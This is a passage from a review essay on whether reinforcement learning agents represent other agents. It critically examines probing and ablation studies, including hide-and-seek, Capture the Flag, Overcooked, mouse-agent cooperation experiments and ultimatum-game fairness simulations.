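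In the artificial version, a subordinate agent moves around a grid that contains one piece of food and a dominant agent, which stands still facing one of four directions. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food the dominant can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food it can see, and loses 0.1 for each step. Labash and colleagues varied whether the subordinate received the scene from its own position or as a fixed map, and whether it moved forward, back, left and right or by compass direction.

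| View | Movement | Ate the food when unseen | Avoided it when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | Relative to own heading | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Map | Compass | 78.5% | 95.9% |
| Map | Relative to own heading | About as above | About as above |
| Own position | Compass | 32.6% | Not stated |

The paper's text gives both 78.5% and 32.6% for the agent with a map and compass movements, but the lower figure presumably belongs to the remaining combination. A high score in the last column is easy to get, since an agent that never moved would score 100%. The best agent did well on both measures, so it distinguished the two cases.

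The differences between agents had more to do with steering than with perspective. When Labash and colleagues trained similar networks only to answer whether the dominant agent could see the food, the ranking reversed. A network given a map passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while one given the agent's own view had reached only about 83% after twenty. Steering is easy for an agent that sees food ahead and can move "forward", but harder for one that has to choose "north" without knowing which way it is facing.

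A behaviour rule is enough to solve this task. The dominant sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it, and there are no obstacles. If the food is at $f$, the dominant at $d$, and $u$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction it faces, the dominant sees the food when

$$(f - d)\cdot u > 0$$

leaving aside food exactly to its side. If the dominant faces east, for example, the subordinate only needs to check whether the food is further east than the dominant. This is the face rule, "avoid food the rival faces", and the task contains no scene in which it gives a different answer from the sight rule. The chimpanzee experiments did include obstacles that hid food, as Labash and colleagues acknowledge.

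The simulator also calculated what the dominant could see and made a 2,000-point difference in reward depend on it, so the agent received something close to a label each time it ate. Because children and chimpanzees pass comparable tests without training on them, Labash and colleagues propose calling success after thousands of episodes of the same task "level 0" perspective taking.

In three of the four agents, a linear probe could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food. Accuracy increased through the layers, peaked around the memory layer and fell slightly towards the output. One would expect this pattern if the network computed the answer gradually and then converted it into a movement. But the task required this information, so finding it in a successful agent is unsurprising.

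### Hiding from a seeker

In hide-and-seek, an agent benefits from tracking what another agent can see, even if it isn't directly rewarded for doing so. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), a hider moves through a simulated 3D space using only images of what is in front of it. It gains 0.001 points for every step it survives and loses 1 point if the seeker, which follows a fixed program, catches it. Chen and colleagues trained hiders in seven versions of the game and tested whether a linear probe could predict from a hider's features whether the seeker could see the hider. The table shows five of the versions.

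| Version of the game | Trained hider | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 64% |
| Slower hider | 81% | 69% |
| Seeker that searches at random | 95% | 65% |
| Extra reward for staying unseen | 95% | 66% |
| Same extra reward, faster hider | 63% | 60% |

The third row is the most useful because the probe did 30 points better on that hider than on an untrained network, even though the hider had no reward for staying unseen. This result is cleaner than Labash and colleagues' for that reason, and because the hider had to find the seeker in the pixels. The space also contained obstacles, so one agent could face the other without seeing it.

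Even so, the hider probably did not represent the seeker's view as such. It had no memory, so it could hardly tell whether a seeker outside its picture was watching from behind. The probe's 95% accuracy suggests that such cases were rare or easy to guess. In most other cases, the answer would depend mainly on whether the picture showed a seeker turned towards the hider. A separate probe for whether the seeker was in the picture scored 96%. To show more than this, a probe would have to succeed on pictures in which the seeker always faces the hider and whether it can see the hider depends only on an obstacle between them, perhaps one low enough to see over from one side.

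Chen and colleagues argue that moderate handicaps lead agents to learn better features, because a fast hider can wait until the seeker approaches and then run. Their fast hiders did tend to stand still until threatened. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only seven versions, but it agrees with the driving results, in which a network became safer while information about other cars' later positions became harder to decode. An agent doesn't need a good model of others to perform well if speed or quick reactions are enough.

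### What Capture the Flag agents know about their team

Team games involve more facts about other agents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The agents played from screen pixels and trained for about 450,000 games, on maps that changed each game.

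The researchers then used linear probes to try to read 200 yes-or-no facts from an agent's memory: 40 questions, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", each applied to five moments from just before to just after the present. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random moment when the fact was true above a random moment when it was false, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags lay dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% on an agent that had trained only with copies of itself. Knowledge about the flags appeared earlier in training than knowledge about the teammate's situation.

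Individual units represented some facts about other players. One unit was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying a flag, and another tracked whether an opponent was carrying the agent's own flag. The information about the teammate was spread over many units after 45,000 games, but by about 200,000 games a single unit represented it.

The agents could have learned these facts without watching the other players closely, because the screen displayed the status of the flags. Jaderberg and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the unit that responded when an opponent had the flag. The influential area moved from the opponent carrying the flag to the on-screen display once an agent had tagged the carrier. The agents could also have learned from reward, since the network received its latest reward as an input and the thirteen events that could add or subtract points included a teammate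 or an opponent picking up a flag. A unit could in principle switch on at one reward and off at another.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the concepts as emerging "purely through RL-based training". The agents also had side tasks, including predicting rewards, but nobody trained them to answer the 200 questions, so it is fair to say that this knowledge emerged. It is less clear that the knowledge is social, because the paper singles out facts about where players are and what they carry, not what they are trying to do or what they can see. The agents' skill carried over to unfamiliar maps and human teammates, probably helped by training with a varied population, so it is unlikely to have come from co-adapting to a few partners.

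### A partner's speed in the kitchen

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested more directly when agents learn about their partners. They trained a network with memory to play Overcooked, a soup-making game. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did. The agent earned reward for delivered soups and, early in training, for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

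Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory. The probes were no better than a baseline at the start of an episode but improved as it went on. They worked best on the agent trained with many partners and much worse on one that couldn't influence what its partner did. The team concludes that agents model their partners when they can act on what they learn.

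However, an agent that had trained with only one partner also carried more information about speed than the agent without influence. It had never needed to tell partners apart, so some of this information must be a by-product of remembering what happened in the kitchen. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, so a network that keeps track of the pot will also carry some information about the partner's speed. The baseline used probes fitted to random numbers. A probe on an untrained network with memory would have shown how much of the information about speed arises in this way.

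Behavioural evidence strengthens the conclusion. Halfway through some episodes, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at preparing with one who was fast at serving. Soup production dropped and then recovered, the agent moved the partner mostly to serving, and its memory came to resemble that of agents paired with fast servers from the start. We would expect these results if the agent used the information in its memory to assign jobs. But the switch changed the kitchen as well as the memory, so it cannot show that the memory caused the new assignment. Researchers could test this by copying the memory formed with a fast server into an agent paired with a fast preparer. If the memory determines the assignment, the agent should give its partner the wrong job at first.

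In another experiment, agents could observe only their own square and what they were holding, not their partners. Those trained with varied partners still made 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. An agent can thus adapt to a partner through the partner's effects on the kitchen, as it might adapt to a slow stove. A partner's speed is not a goal, a viewpoint or a belief, so a representation of it isn't yet a social concept.

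*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses how well an agent predicts its partner's next action as a proxy for partner modelling. The researchers obtain the predicted action from the agent's own forecast of the kitchen's next state, so the test requires an agent with a built-in ability to forecast. Predicting one step is also weak evidence about goals, for the same reason as in driving.

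### Emergent collaboration from built-in beliefs

*Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2019) appears to report what the probing studies were designed to find. In its kitchen game, a chef and an assistant take turns adding ingredients. Only the chef knows which of four dishes to make, and one wrong ingredient ends the game. The assistant keeps a probability for each dish and updates it by Bayes' rule after each ingredient the chef adds, much as the inverse-planning program did with goals in BIB.

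In an example from the paper, the dishes are the sets of numbered ingredients (0, 1, 2, 6), (2, 2, 4, 8, 9), (2, 3, 6, 7, 7) and (1, 2, 2, 8, 9), and the chef has to make the third. Suppose the assistant initially gives each dish a 25% probability and assumes that the chef picks ingredients at random from the right one. If the chef adds ingredient 2, the probability of the third dish falls to 16%, because ingredient 2 makes up a larger share of the other dishes. If the chef instead adds ingredient 3, which only the third dish contains, the probability rises to 100%. The trained chef added ingredient 3 first.

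The designers built the beliefs into the system. They also gave each agent an estimate of its partner's beliefs and trained that estimate on information about the partner's actual beliefs, which agents shared during training. The agents developed a way of signalling in which the chef tends to begin with an ingredient found only in the target dish. Nobody programmed that habit, but it follows naturally from choosing actions by their effect on the partner's belief.

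The signals still worked with other partners. When Yuan and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, success fell only from 95% to 93%, whereas a rival method's success without these estimates fell from 95% to 38%. Removing the estimate of the partner's belief lowered the score with new partners to 88%, so most of the robustness came from other parts of the design. Changing partners had a larger effect in a game about scheduling appointments, where success fell from 95% to 70%.

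The result is good evidence that built-in beliefs help agents settle on signals that strangers can understand, but it doesn't show that theory of mind emerged. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) also builds in models of what other agents believe about others' beliefs, and reports that agents with these models outperform agents without them.

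### Levels of evidence and the missing test of belief

Every probing study reached the first level of evidence, because the information could be decoded. None reached the third, because none changed a representation and observed the agent's behaviour. The table shows how each study did on the other two levels, with the behaviour of Yuan and colleagues' agents for comparison.

| Study | Information about others | More explicit than in | Behaviour carried over to |
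|---|---|---|---|
| Matiisen and colleagues | A partner's final landmark | The raw input | Fixed-goal partners, after shuffled training |
| Labash and colleagues | Whether a rival sees the food | The raw input | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the seeker sees the hider | An untrained network | Not tested |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Who is carrying a flag | Earlier stages of training | New maps and human teammates |
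| Mon-Williams and colleagues | A partner's speed at two jobs | Not shown | Partners with new speeds |
| Yuan and colleagues | Beliefs, built in | Not applicable | Partners from another training run |

The strongest evidence on explicitness and on transfer comes from different studies. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents represent a viewpoint, but they did not test their hiders against a new kind of seeker. The Capture the Flag agents coped with new teammates, but the facts decoded from them were mostly physical.

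No published study appears to have decoded another agent's false belief from agents trained only by task reward. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran their false-belief test on an observer that did not act. Most of the tasks above involved no false beliefs to decode. The landmark agents received everyone's position at every step, and the dominant agent in the food task never acted on what it had seen.

Hide-and-seek is an exception that seems to have gone unnoticed. When the seeker loses sight of the hider, its program sends it to where it last saw the hider. If the hider has since moved, the seeker behaves as if it had a false belief. A hider could exploit this by moving behind a wall while the seeker heads for the old location, but Chen and colleagues' hider had no memory, so it could not track where the seeker had last seen it. Researchers could train a hider with memory and compare pairs of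 moments at which the hider sees the same image but the seeker last saw it in different places. If a probe could tell these moments apart, the difference would have to come from the hider's memory of what the seeker had seen, or at least of where the two had last been in view of each other.

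## Disabling parts of agent networks, and comparisons with mice

Two studies from the same group at UCLA compared artificial agents with mice and disabled parts of the agents' networks. In both studies, the agents chased or cooperated less well after parts were disabled. This is better evidence than a probe can give that the agents used information about one another, although they were probably using the other's position, not its goal. A third study reports units that respond both to an agent's own distress and to another's, but these units may result from the way the game codes distress.

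### What an intervention has to control for

If an agent chases less well after researchers switch off part of its network, it was using that part for something, but not necessarily to represent the other agent. Damage to steering would also make it chase worse. Suppose a chaser normally catches its partner 20 times per game and visits 40 new squares. If it makes only 8 catches after the change but still visits 40 squares, the part mattered mainly for chasing. If its visits also fall, to 16 squares, the change has probably damaged movement in general. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour that doesn't involve the partner as well as behaviour that does.

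Researchers also need to know whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect. The usual control removes an equal number of random units, or random patterns of activity that account for as much of the variance. This control can still be a poor match, because some parts of a network influence its output far more than others. A large deletion can also put the network into states that never occurred in training, where its behaviour reveals little about how it normally works. Small edits with a specific predicted effect, like those in the driving study, are less likely to cause this problem.

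### Shared activity in pairs of mice

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) looked for activity shared by two interacting brains. They recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour, covering 3,331 inhibitory neurons in 14 pairs of mice and 9,006 excitatory neurons in 13 pairs. The mice in each pair were strangers, and spent ten minutes separated by an opaque divider and then twenty minutes together.

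To find the common activity, the team used partial least squares correlation. Let $X$ contain the activity of one mouse's neurons at $T$ moments and $Y$ the activity of the other's, with each neuron scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method finds a weighted sum of the first mouse's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that vary together as much as possible. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, and so on. One matrix decomposition gives them all:

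$$\frac{1}{T}XY^\top = W_X\,\Delta\,W_Y^\top$$

The left side contains the covariance of every neuron in one mouse with every neuron in the other. Each column of $W_X$ contains the weights for one weighted sum of the first mouse's neural activity, and the matching column of $W_Y$ contains the weights for the second mouse. The diagonal of $\Delta$ gives the covariance between each pair of sums, from largest to smallest.

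Suppose the first mouse has two neurons, A and B, and the second has two neurons, C and D. A and B have covariances of 0.3 and 0.4 with C, and neither varies with D. The best weights are then 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B in the first mouse, and all the weight goes to C in the second. The covariance of the two weighted sums is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, which is higher than for A or B alone. The remaining pattern in the first mouse, $0.8A - 0.6B$, has a covariance of zero with C, so it is unique to that mouse.

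Zhang and colleagues counted a pattern as shared only if it exceeded 97.5% of the results from shifting one mouse's recording in time by random amounts. When the mice were together, about 30% of the variance in the inhibitory neurons was shared, compared with 5% in the excitatory ones. They found no significant shared patterns when the divider separated the mice. Social behaviours such as attacking and sniffing explained more of the shared activity than non-social behaviours did, while the reverse was true of the unique activity.

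### The chaser and the explorer

Removing a pattern spread over many neurons is very difficult in a live mouse, so the team turned to artificial agents. In their game, an "explorer" tried to visit new squares on a 10 by 10 grid, and a "chaser" tried to block it by colliding with it. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, which received the agent's own position, and the other agent's position if it was within the surrounding 7 by 7 squares. Both agents learned from rewards over 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps each. In a non-social version of the game, collisions earned no extra reward and the agents couldn't see each other.

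Chasers in the social game learned to follow the explorer, while those in the non-social game collided no more often than untrained ones. This is unsurprising, since only the social game rewarded collisions. More interestingly, trained social agents also had significantly more shared patterns of activity than non-social agents, and a classifier could identify collisions, approaches and escapes from their activity. Zhang and colleagues also found shared patterns in three other games. In one of these, an agent gains a point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points.

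They then removed the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's activity $h$ before it chose each move:

$$h' = (I - PP^\top)\,h$$

The columns of $P$ are the ten patterns. In the two-neuron example, if A is at 2 and B is at 1, the shared sum is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting 2 times the shared pattern leaves A at 0.8 and B at −0.6, which is the unique pattern.

After the shared patterns were removed, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away on average. Removing 25 random patterns that accounted for about as much variance had no significant effect. This is evidence that the chaser used something in the shared patterns. It reaches the third level of evidence more directly than the driving study did, because the researchers measured the agent's behavior instead of decoding a plan.

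It is less clear whether the damage was specific to social behavior. All three outcome measures involve the partner, so they don't show whether the chaser also got worse at visiting new squares, which it was rewarded for too. A chaser that had become bad at moving around in general would probably have done worse on all three. Removing random patterns may also have been too weak a control. The chaser picks its move from four weighted sums of its 256 units, one for each direction, and the shared patterns may have contributed far more to those sums than the random ones did, even though the two had equal variance. A stricter control would remove patterns that influence the moves as strongly as the shared ones but carry no information about the explorer.

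### Correlation without representing the other

Two people watching the same film will have correlated brain activity even if neither knows that the other exists. Correlated activity therefore does not require either individual to represent the other. In the chasing game, the chaser follows the explorer, so the two are often in the same part of the grid. Each network receives its own position as input, so units that respond to the top left corner, for example, will tend to be active in both networks at once. Several of the controls are relevant to whether shared inputs like these explain the correlation.

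| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice on either side of a divider | Both brains change in step during any recording | No significant shared patterns |
| Mice from different pairs | All mice go through the same procedure | Correlation not above chance |
| Non-social agents that can see each other | Both networks receive similar input | Almost no shared patterns |
| Moments when agents act differently | Both agents make the same moves | Identical moves don't explain the shared patterns |
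| Partner's behaviour, after allowing for the agent's own | Each network represents only itself | Partner's behaviour explains additional activity |

The first four comparisons don't rule out the explanation based on position. Non-social agents that can see each other still have no reason to stay close, so their positions needn't be correlated. The last comparison is the most informative because the analysis included both agents' positions and moves. The partner's behaviour explained activity that the agent's own behaviour could not, and explained more in the strongest shared pattern than in the network as a whole. The chaser's network therefore contains information about the explorer.

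That information may be only the location of a moving target. The chaser receives the explorer's square as input whenever it is near and earns reward for reaching it, so it would need the same information to chase a ball. Researchers could test this by replacing the explorer with a marker that follows a recorded path. If the chaser's activity still matched the original explorer's recorded activity, the match would not depend on live interaction between two agents. To show that the chaser represents the explorer's goal, they could check whether it heads for squares the explorer has yet to visit and cuts it off there.

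In the mice, too, much of the shared activity could have other causes. The measured behaviour of both animals explained about 28% of the shared activity in inhibitory neurons. That includes about 6% explained by movements of the partner that weren't coordinated with the mouse's own, which is hard to account for unless the neurons respond to the other mouse. But most of the shared activity is unexplained, and pairs that fought more had more shared activity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fighting mice pay closer attention to each other. Both mice are also likely to become agitated at the same moments, which would produce shared activity without either representing the other.

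### Waiting for a partner

Cooperation is different because an agent has to time its action to fit someone else's. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of mice, separated by a transparent divider, to poke their noses into separate ports. Both mice received water if they poked within 3 seconds of each other, a limit the researchers later cut to 0.75 seconds. After training, 76% of the 38 pairs did better than chance. The mice learned to approach their partner's side, to wait near the port until the partner arrived, and to touch noses through holes in the divider before poking.

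The mice performed worse when an opaque divider blocked their view, and no better than chance when one mouse could earn water alone and only the second needed to coordinate. Jiang and colleagues take the second result as evidence against copying, since the second mouse could have succeeded by imitating the first. But the first mouse no longer had any reason to wait, which made the task harder regardless of what the second mouse understood.

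The experiments on the mouse brain come closer to the ideal set of controls than those on agents in the chasing study. Jiang and colleagues recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, where some neurons responded to the partner's distance from its port. The opaque divider cut the proportion of these neurons by 76%, compared with 23% for neurons that responded to the mouse's own distance. When a drug silenced neurons in this area, the pairs made fewer well-timed pokes, although the total number of pokes did not change significantly. The mice still moved around an open space normally and preferred company in a standard test of sociability. The drug did not reduce well-timed pokes in mice without the engineered receptor it acts on. In another experiment, silencing the area with light for one second before a poke reduced success, while silencing it just after a poke did not affect the next trial.

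The artificial agents played a similar game, each on its own side of a barrier and with its own network of 256 units. They had to reach their ports within two time steps of each other, and their reward was

$$4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{steps}}$$

where $N_{\text{correct}}$ counts successful joint pokes, $N_{\text{miss}}$ counts pokes without the partner and $N_{\text{steps}}$ counts time steps. The ports moved between trials, so the agents couldn't rely on a fixed rhythm. Like the mice, they learned to wait. An agent paused or backed away when its partner had further to go, and agents that waited more cooperated better.

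Removing the partner's position from an agent's input sharply reduced successful joint pokes but didn't affect agents that had learned to collect water alone. This rules out general damage, but it tests the input rather than what the network computes from it. The more relevant experiment disabled units associated with two decisions, to "hold" while the partner was far away and to "proceed" once it was close. Cooperation "dropped dramatically", according to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same task, reports that silencing units for waiting changed behaviour in a different way from silencing units for starting to move. General damage should have much the same effect whichever units are disabled, so this difference counts against it.

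Even so, the units may control pausing and moving without representing anything about the partner. Training the same agents to wait for a gate that opens and closes could test this. If silencing the "hold" units also stopped the agents from waiting for the gate, the units would control waiting in general. The cooperative task can be solved with the rule "wait while the partner is further from its port than I am from mine". An agent three steps away whose partner is six steps away would wait for three steps. This rule only requires comparing two distances, so the agent doesn't need to represent what its partner wants or knows.

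The agents' estimates of future reward suggest that they at least combined the two distances. An agent's estimate rose when its partner poked, but only if the agent was one or two steps from its own port. At three or more steps, the agent was too far away to respond in time, and the partner's poke affected its estimate no more than it did in agents that had learned to work alone.

Weizhe Hong, the senior author, told UCLA Health that the parallels between mice and agents point to "fundamental computational principles" of cooperation. The similarity is real, but the researchers designed the agents' game to match the mouse task, and doing well at either requires tracking the partner and waiting for it. Similarities that the task doesn't require would be stronger evidence of a common principle.

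The dissertation also tested whether agents could cope with new social situations. Some agents had two attention heads, components that select which parts of the input to use. This design was based on findings about the brain, but the heads learned their separate roles during training, one focusing on the partner and the other on the surroundings. Agents with two heads did significantly better in new social situations and environments than agents with one.

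### Units that respond to two players' distress

An agent can track a partner's position without representing that something is bad for the partner. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for units that respond to distress the way mirror neurons respond to actions. Mirror neurons, first found in macaques, are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

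In the game, Frog and Toad travel along a strip of 32 squares. Rough ground drains their energy, and a player that runs out gets stuck. The strip scrolls forward only if both players keep moving, so one stuck player soon holds up the other. A player can hop, jump for flies to regain energy, leap over five squares, or help by giving up one unit of energy so that the other gains two. The network receives 100 numbers that describe the state of the game and chooses Frog's action. Wyrick generated about six million game states with random moves, wrote a function that labels each state with roughly the best action, and trained the network to reproduce the labels rather than to learn by playing.

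Wyrick tried 50 configurations and examined one network closely. It had two hidden layers of 17 units and chose the labelled action 92% of the time. Four units in its first layer were more active when either player was in distress than when neither was. He scored each unit by the smaller of its two increases in activity, one for Frog's distress and one for Toad's, so a unit that responded to only one player got no credit.

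A much simpler explanation lies in the input. A hopping Frog appears as the number 4 and a hopping Toad as 5, but either player in distress appears as 9. The table compares unit 3 in the network's first layer, counting from zero, with a hypothetical unit that adds up the numbers in the players' row and responds only to the amount above 9.

| Who is in distress | Numbers in the players' row | Sum above 9 | Unit's average activity |
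|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Frog | 9 and 5 | 5 | 0.048 |
| Toad | 4 and 9 | 4 | 0.040 |
| Both | 9 and 9 | 9 | 0.101 |

The match is close, although players in the real data also jump, leap and help, which have their own codes. The unit may therefore respond to large numbers in one part of the input. Wyrick sees the identical code as useful because it makes the two players hard to tell apart when both are in distress, which encourages a shared representation. But it also means the game's designer had already decided that the two kinds of distress are alike. A fairer test would give Frog's and Toad's distress unrelated codes and check whether the same units still responded to both.

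The link to helping is also weak. Wyrick traced the strongest positive connections from the four units to a second-layer unit that favours leaping, which he calls self-preservation. One route to helping uses only units that respond mainly to Toad's distress. Another combines both kinds of unit, and Wyrick describes it as a basis for "affective empathy", but its largest input also comes from a unit specific to Toad. He did not disable any of these units, so nobody knows whether the network would help less without them. In one example of training over time, the mirror score peaked early and then declined while the network kept improving, which suggests that good play doesn't depend on a high mirror score. The only replication the preprint mentions is Wyrick's own follow-up with transformers.

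"Distress" in this game is a low energy level with a code attached. It carries no reward for the network, which never plays during training, never runs out of energy and only learns which of four labels goes with each state. The helping doesn't show concern for Toad either, because Frog can't advance for long while Toad is stuck, and a player that cared only about its own score would also help. A more informative version would train Frog by reward and sometimes let it go on alone. If Frog helped only when Toad blocked the way, it would be treating Toad's distress as an obstacle. The helping would need another explanation if Frog also gave up energy for Toad when it had nothing to gain, provided that Toad's score was not part of Frog's reward.

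## Fairness, norms and punishment in agent populations

Agents can divide things evenly without representing fairness. A fair outcome concerns who ended up with what, and it can come about by luck, as when two foragers gather five berries each because the berries happened to grow evenly. A fair policy is a way of acting that reliably produces fair outcomes, such as always offering half. A concept of fairness is a representation that an agent could apply to new cases, for example to recognise that an equal split is unfair when one party did all the work. Fair policies can arise among agents that nobody rewarded for fairness. None of the studies below shows that agents have a concept of fairness, although agents that learn from one another's punishments do come to represent something close to "forbidden".

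### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. In experiments, proposers mostly offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

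*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents that care only about their own payoff could learn to behave like this. Two agents took turns as proposer. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the money, and at the same time the responder chose one of those three shares as the least it would accept.

The agents learned by Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state here was the pair of choices made in the previous round, so a table had nine rows and three columns, and each agent had one table per role. After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

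$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the payoff and $s'$ is the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose an entry is 4, the payoff is 0.5 and the best entry in the new row is 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the entry becomes $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (0.5 + 4.5) = 4.1$. The agents picked the action with the highest entry in the current row 99% of the time and picked at random otherwise.

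With these values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, most agents ended up offering and demanding half. The result depended on the size of the low offer. When it was 0.1, nearly all choices after 100 million rounds were even splits. At 0.25 the share was about 80%, and at 0.45 the agents chose the low option and the even split about equally often. The even split also dominated in a ring of 50 agents that each played with two neighbours.

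Agents that gave little weight to the future settled on low offers and low demands instead, because holding out for more benefits only a patient responder. A responder that is used to receiving 0.3 and demands 0.5 loses 0.3 if the proposer doesn't raise its offer in the same round. If the proposer then gives in, the responder gains an extra 0.2 in every later round, which is worth $0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ today. This is 1.8 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only about 0.02 when $\gamma$ is 0.1. Even a patient responder doesn't benefit from demanding 0.8, because that so often leads to no deal, and the agents gave it up early in training.

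### An even split with no entry for fairness

To see what such a table contains, suppose each agent keeps one role, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the two have settled on an even split. Receiving 0.5 in every round is then worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. Suppose also that the pair soon returns to the even split after any departure, which simplifies the transitions Zheng and colleagues observed.

If the proposer offers 0.3, the deal fails, so the offer is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. An offer of 0.8 leaves the proposer 0.2 this round and is worth 4.7. If the responder demands 0.8, the deal also fails. If the responder lowers its demand to 0.3, it still receives 0.5 this round, but the proposer takes advantage by offering 0.3 in the next round. The lower demand is therefore worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.81 \times 5 = 4.82$.

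| Row for "both chose 0.5 last round" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's values for each offer | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| Responder's values for each demand | 4.82 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

Both agents pick 0.5, and every table entry is a forecast of the agent's own payoff. If they had settled on the low offer instead, the entries for continuing would have been 7 for the proposer and 3 for the responder. Nothing in the tables would mark that arrangement as unfair, and neither agent could compare the two numbers because each has only its own table.

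The table also has rows only for the nine pairs of choices, so an agent that had earned all the money beforehand would use the same row and make the same offer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising one's own long-term reward is enough to produce fair acts, and their simulations support this. But the agents have learned a fair policy without learning a concept they could use to recognise when half is the wrong share.

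The policy is also sensitive to what the proposer can observe. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), payoff-maximising agents went back to low offers and low demands when the proposer saw only its own last offer and not the responder's demand. The even split had evidently depended on the proposer seeing the responder raise its demand. Human proposers don't necessarily have that information, so the original result is a doubtful explanation of why people offer half.

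The same conditions also produce cooperation in other games. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Agents that retained past experience and valued future rewards learned to cooperate by repeating choices that had brought high rewards and changing those that hadn't. This suggests that the even split is one result of repeated dealings between patient agents and has little to do with equality. Both ultimatum studies made 0.5 the only option between a low and a very generous offer. A simple check would be to replace 0.5 with 0.6. If the agents settled on 0.6, it would mean that they converge on the highest demand a proposer will meet, which happened to be half in the original game.

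### Fairness as part of the reward

Other researchers have built fairness into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from behavioural economics. Agent $i$ maximises

$$r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward, $N$ is the number of agents, and $e_j$ is a running total of agent $j$'s recent rewards, in which older ones count less. The weight $a$ penalises having less than others, a crude model of envy, and $b$ penalises having more, a crude model of guilt. The best values Hughes and colleagues found were 5 and 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a recent total of 10 and the others have 2 each. Guilt costs the leader $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$, while envy costs each of the others $(5/4) \times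 8 = 10$.

In one game, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Ordinary agents failed at this, but in groups of five agents with guilt, two regularly cleaned and the total harvest rose. In another game, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. One envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples by fining those who overharvested. Each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

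Hughes and colleagues also tried a game in which one agent has all the apples and can press a button to send the uneaten ones to another. The recipient can't refuse or retaliate, so the first agent gains nothing by sharing, even in the long run. Ordinary agents didn't press the button, but agents with guilt often did. In a related game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. An agent can therefore know how others are doing and still harm them, as the distinction between predicting and valuing implies.

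The formula built in a concern for inequality, and each agent could observe everyone's recent rewards, so the agents did not discover that inequality matters. They learned how to reduce it by cleaning, giving, fining or destroying. The formula also leaves out effort. If two agents do all the cleaning and everyone eats the same number of apples, its measure of unfairness is zero.

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each agent had one Q-table for its payoff and another for a "fairness reward", which it received whenever both players got the same amount. It chose actions by a weighted sum of the two tables' values. As the weight on fairness increased, the share of proposers offering half rose from about 85% to nearly 100%. In some states, a proposer's payoff table gave the low offer a higher value, but its fairness table outweighed this. Some entries in these agents therefore represent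 fairness, but only because the designers defined the reward that those entries predict.

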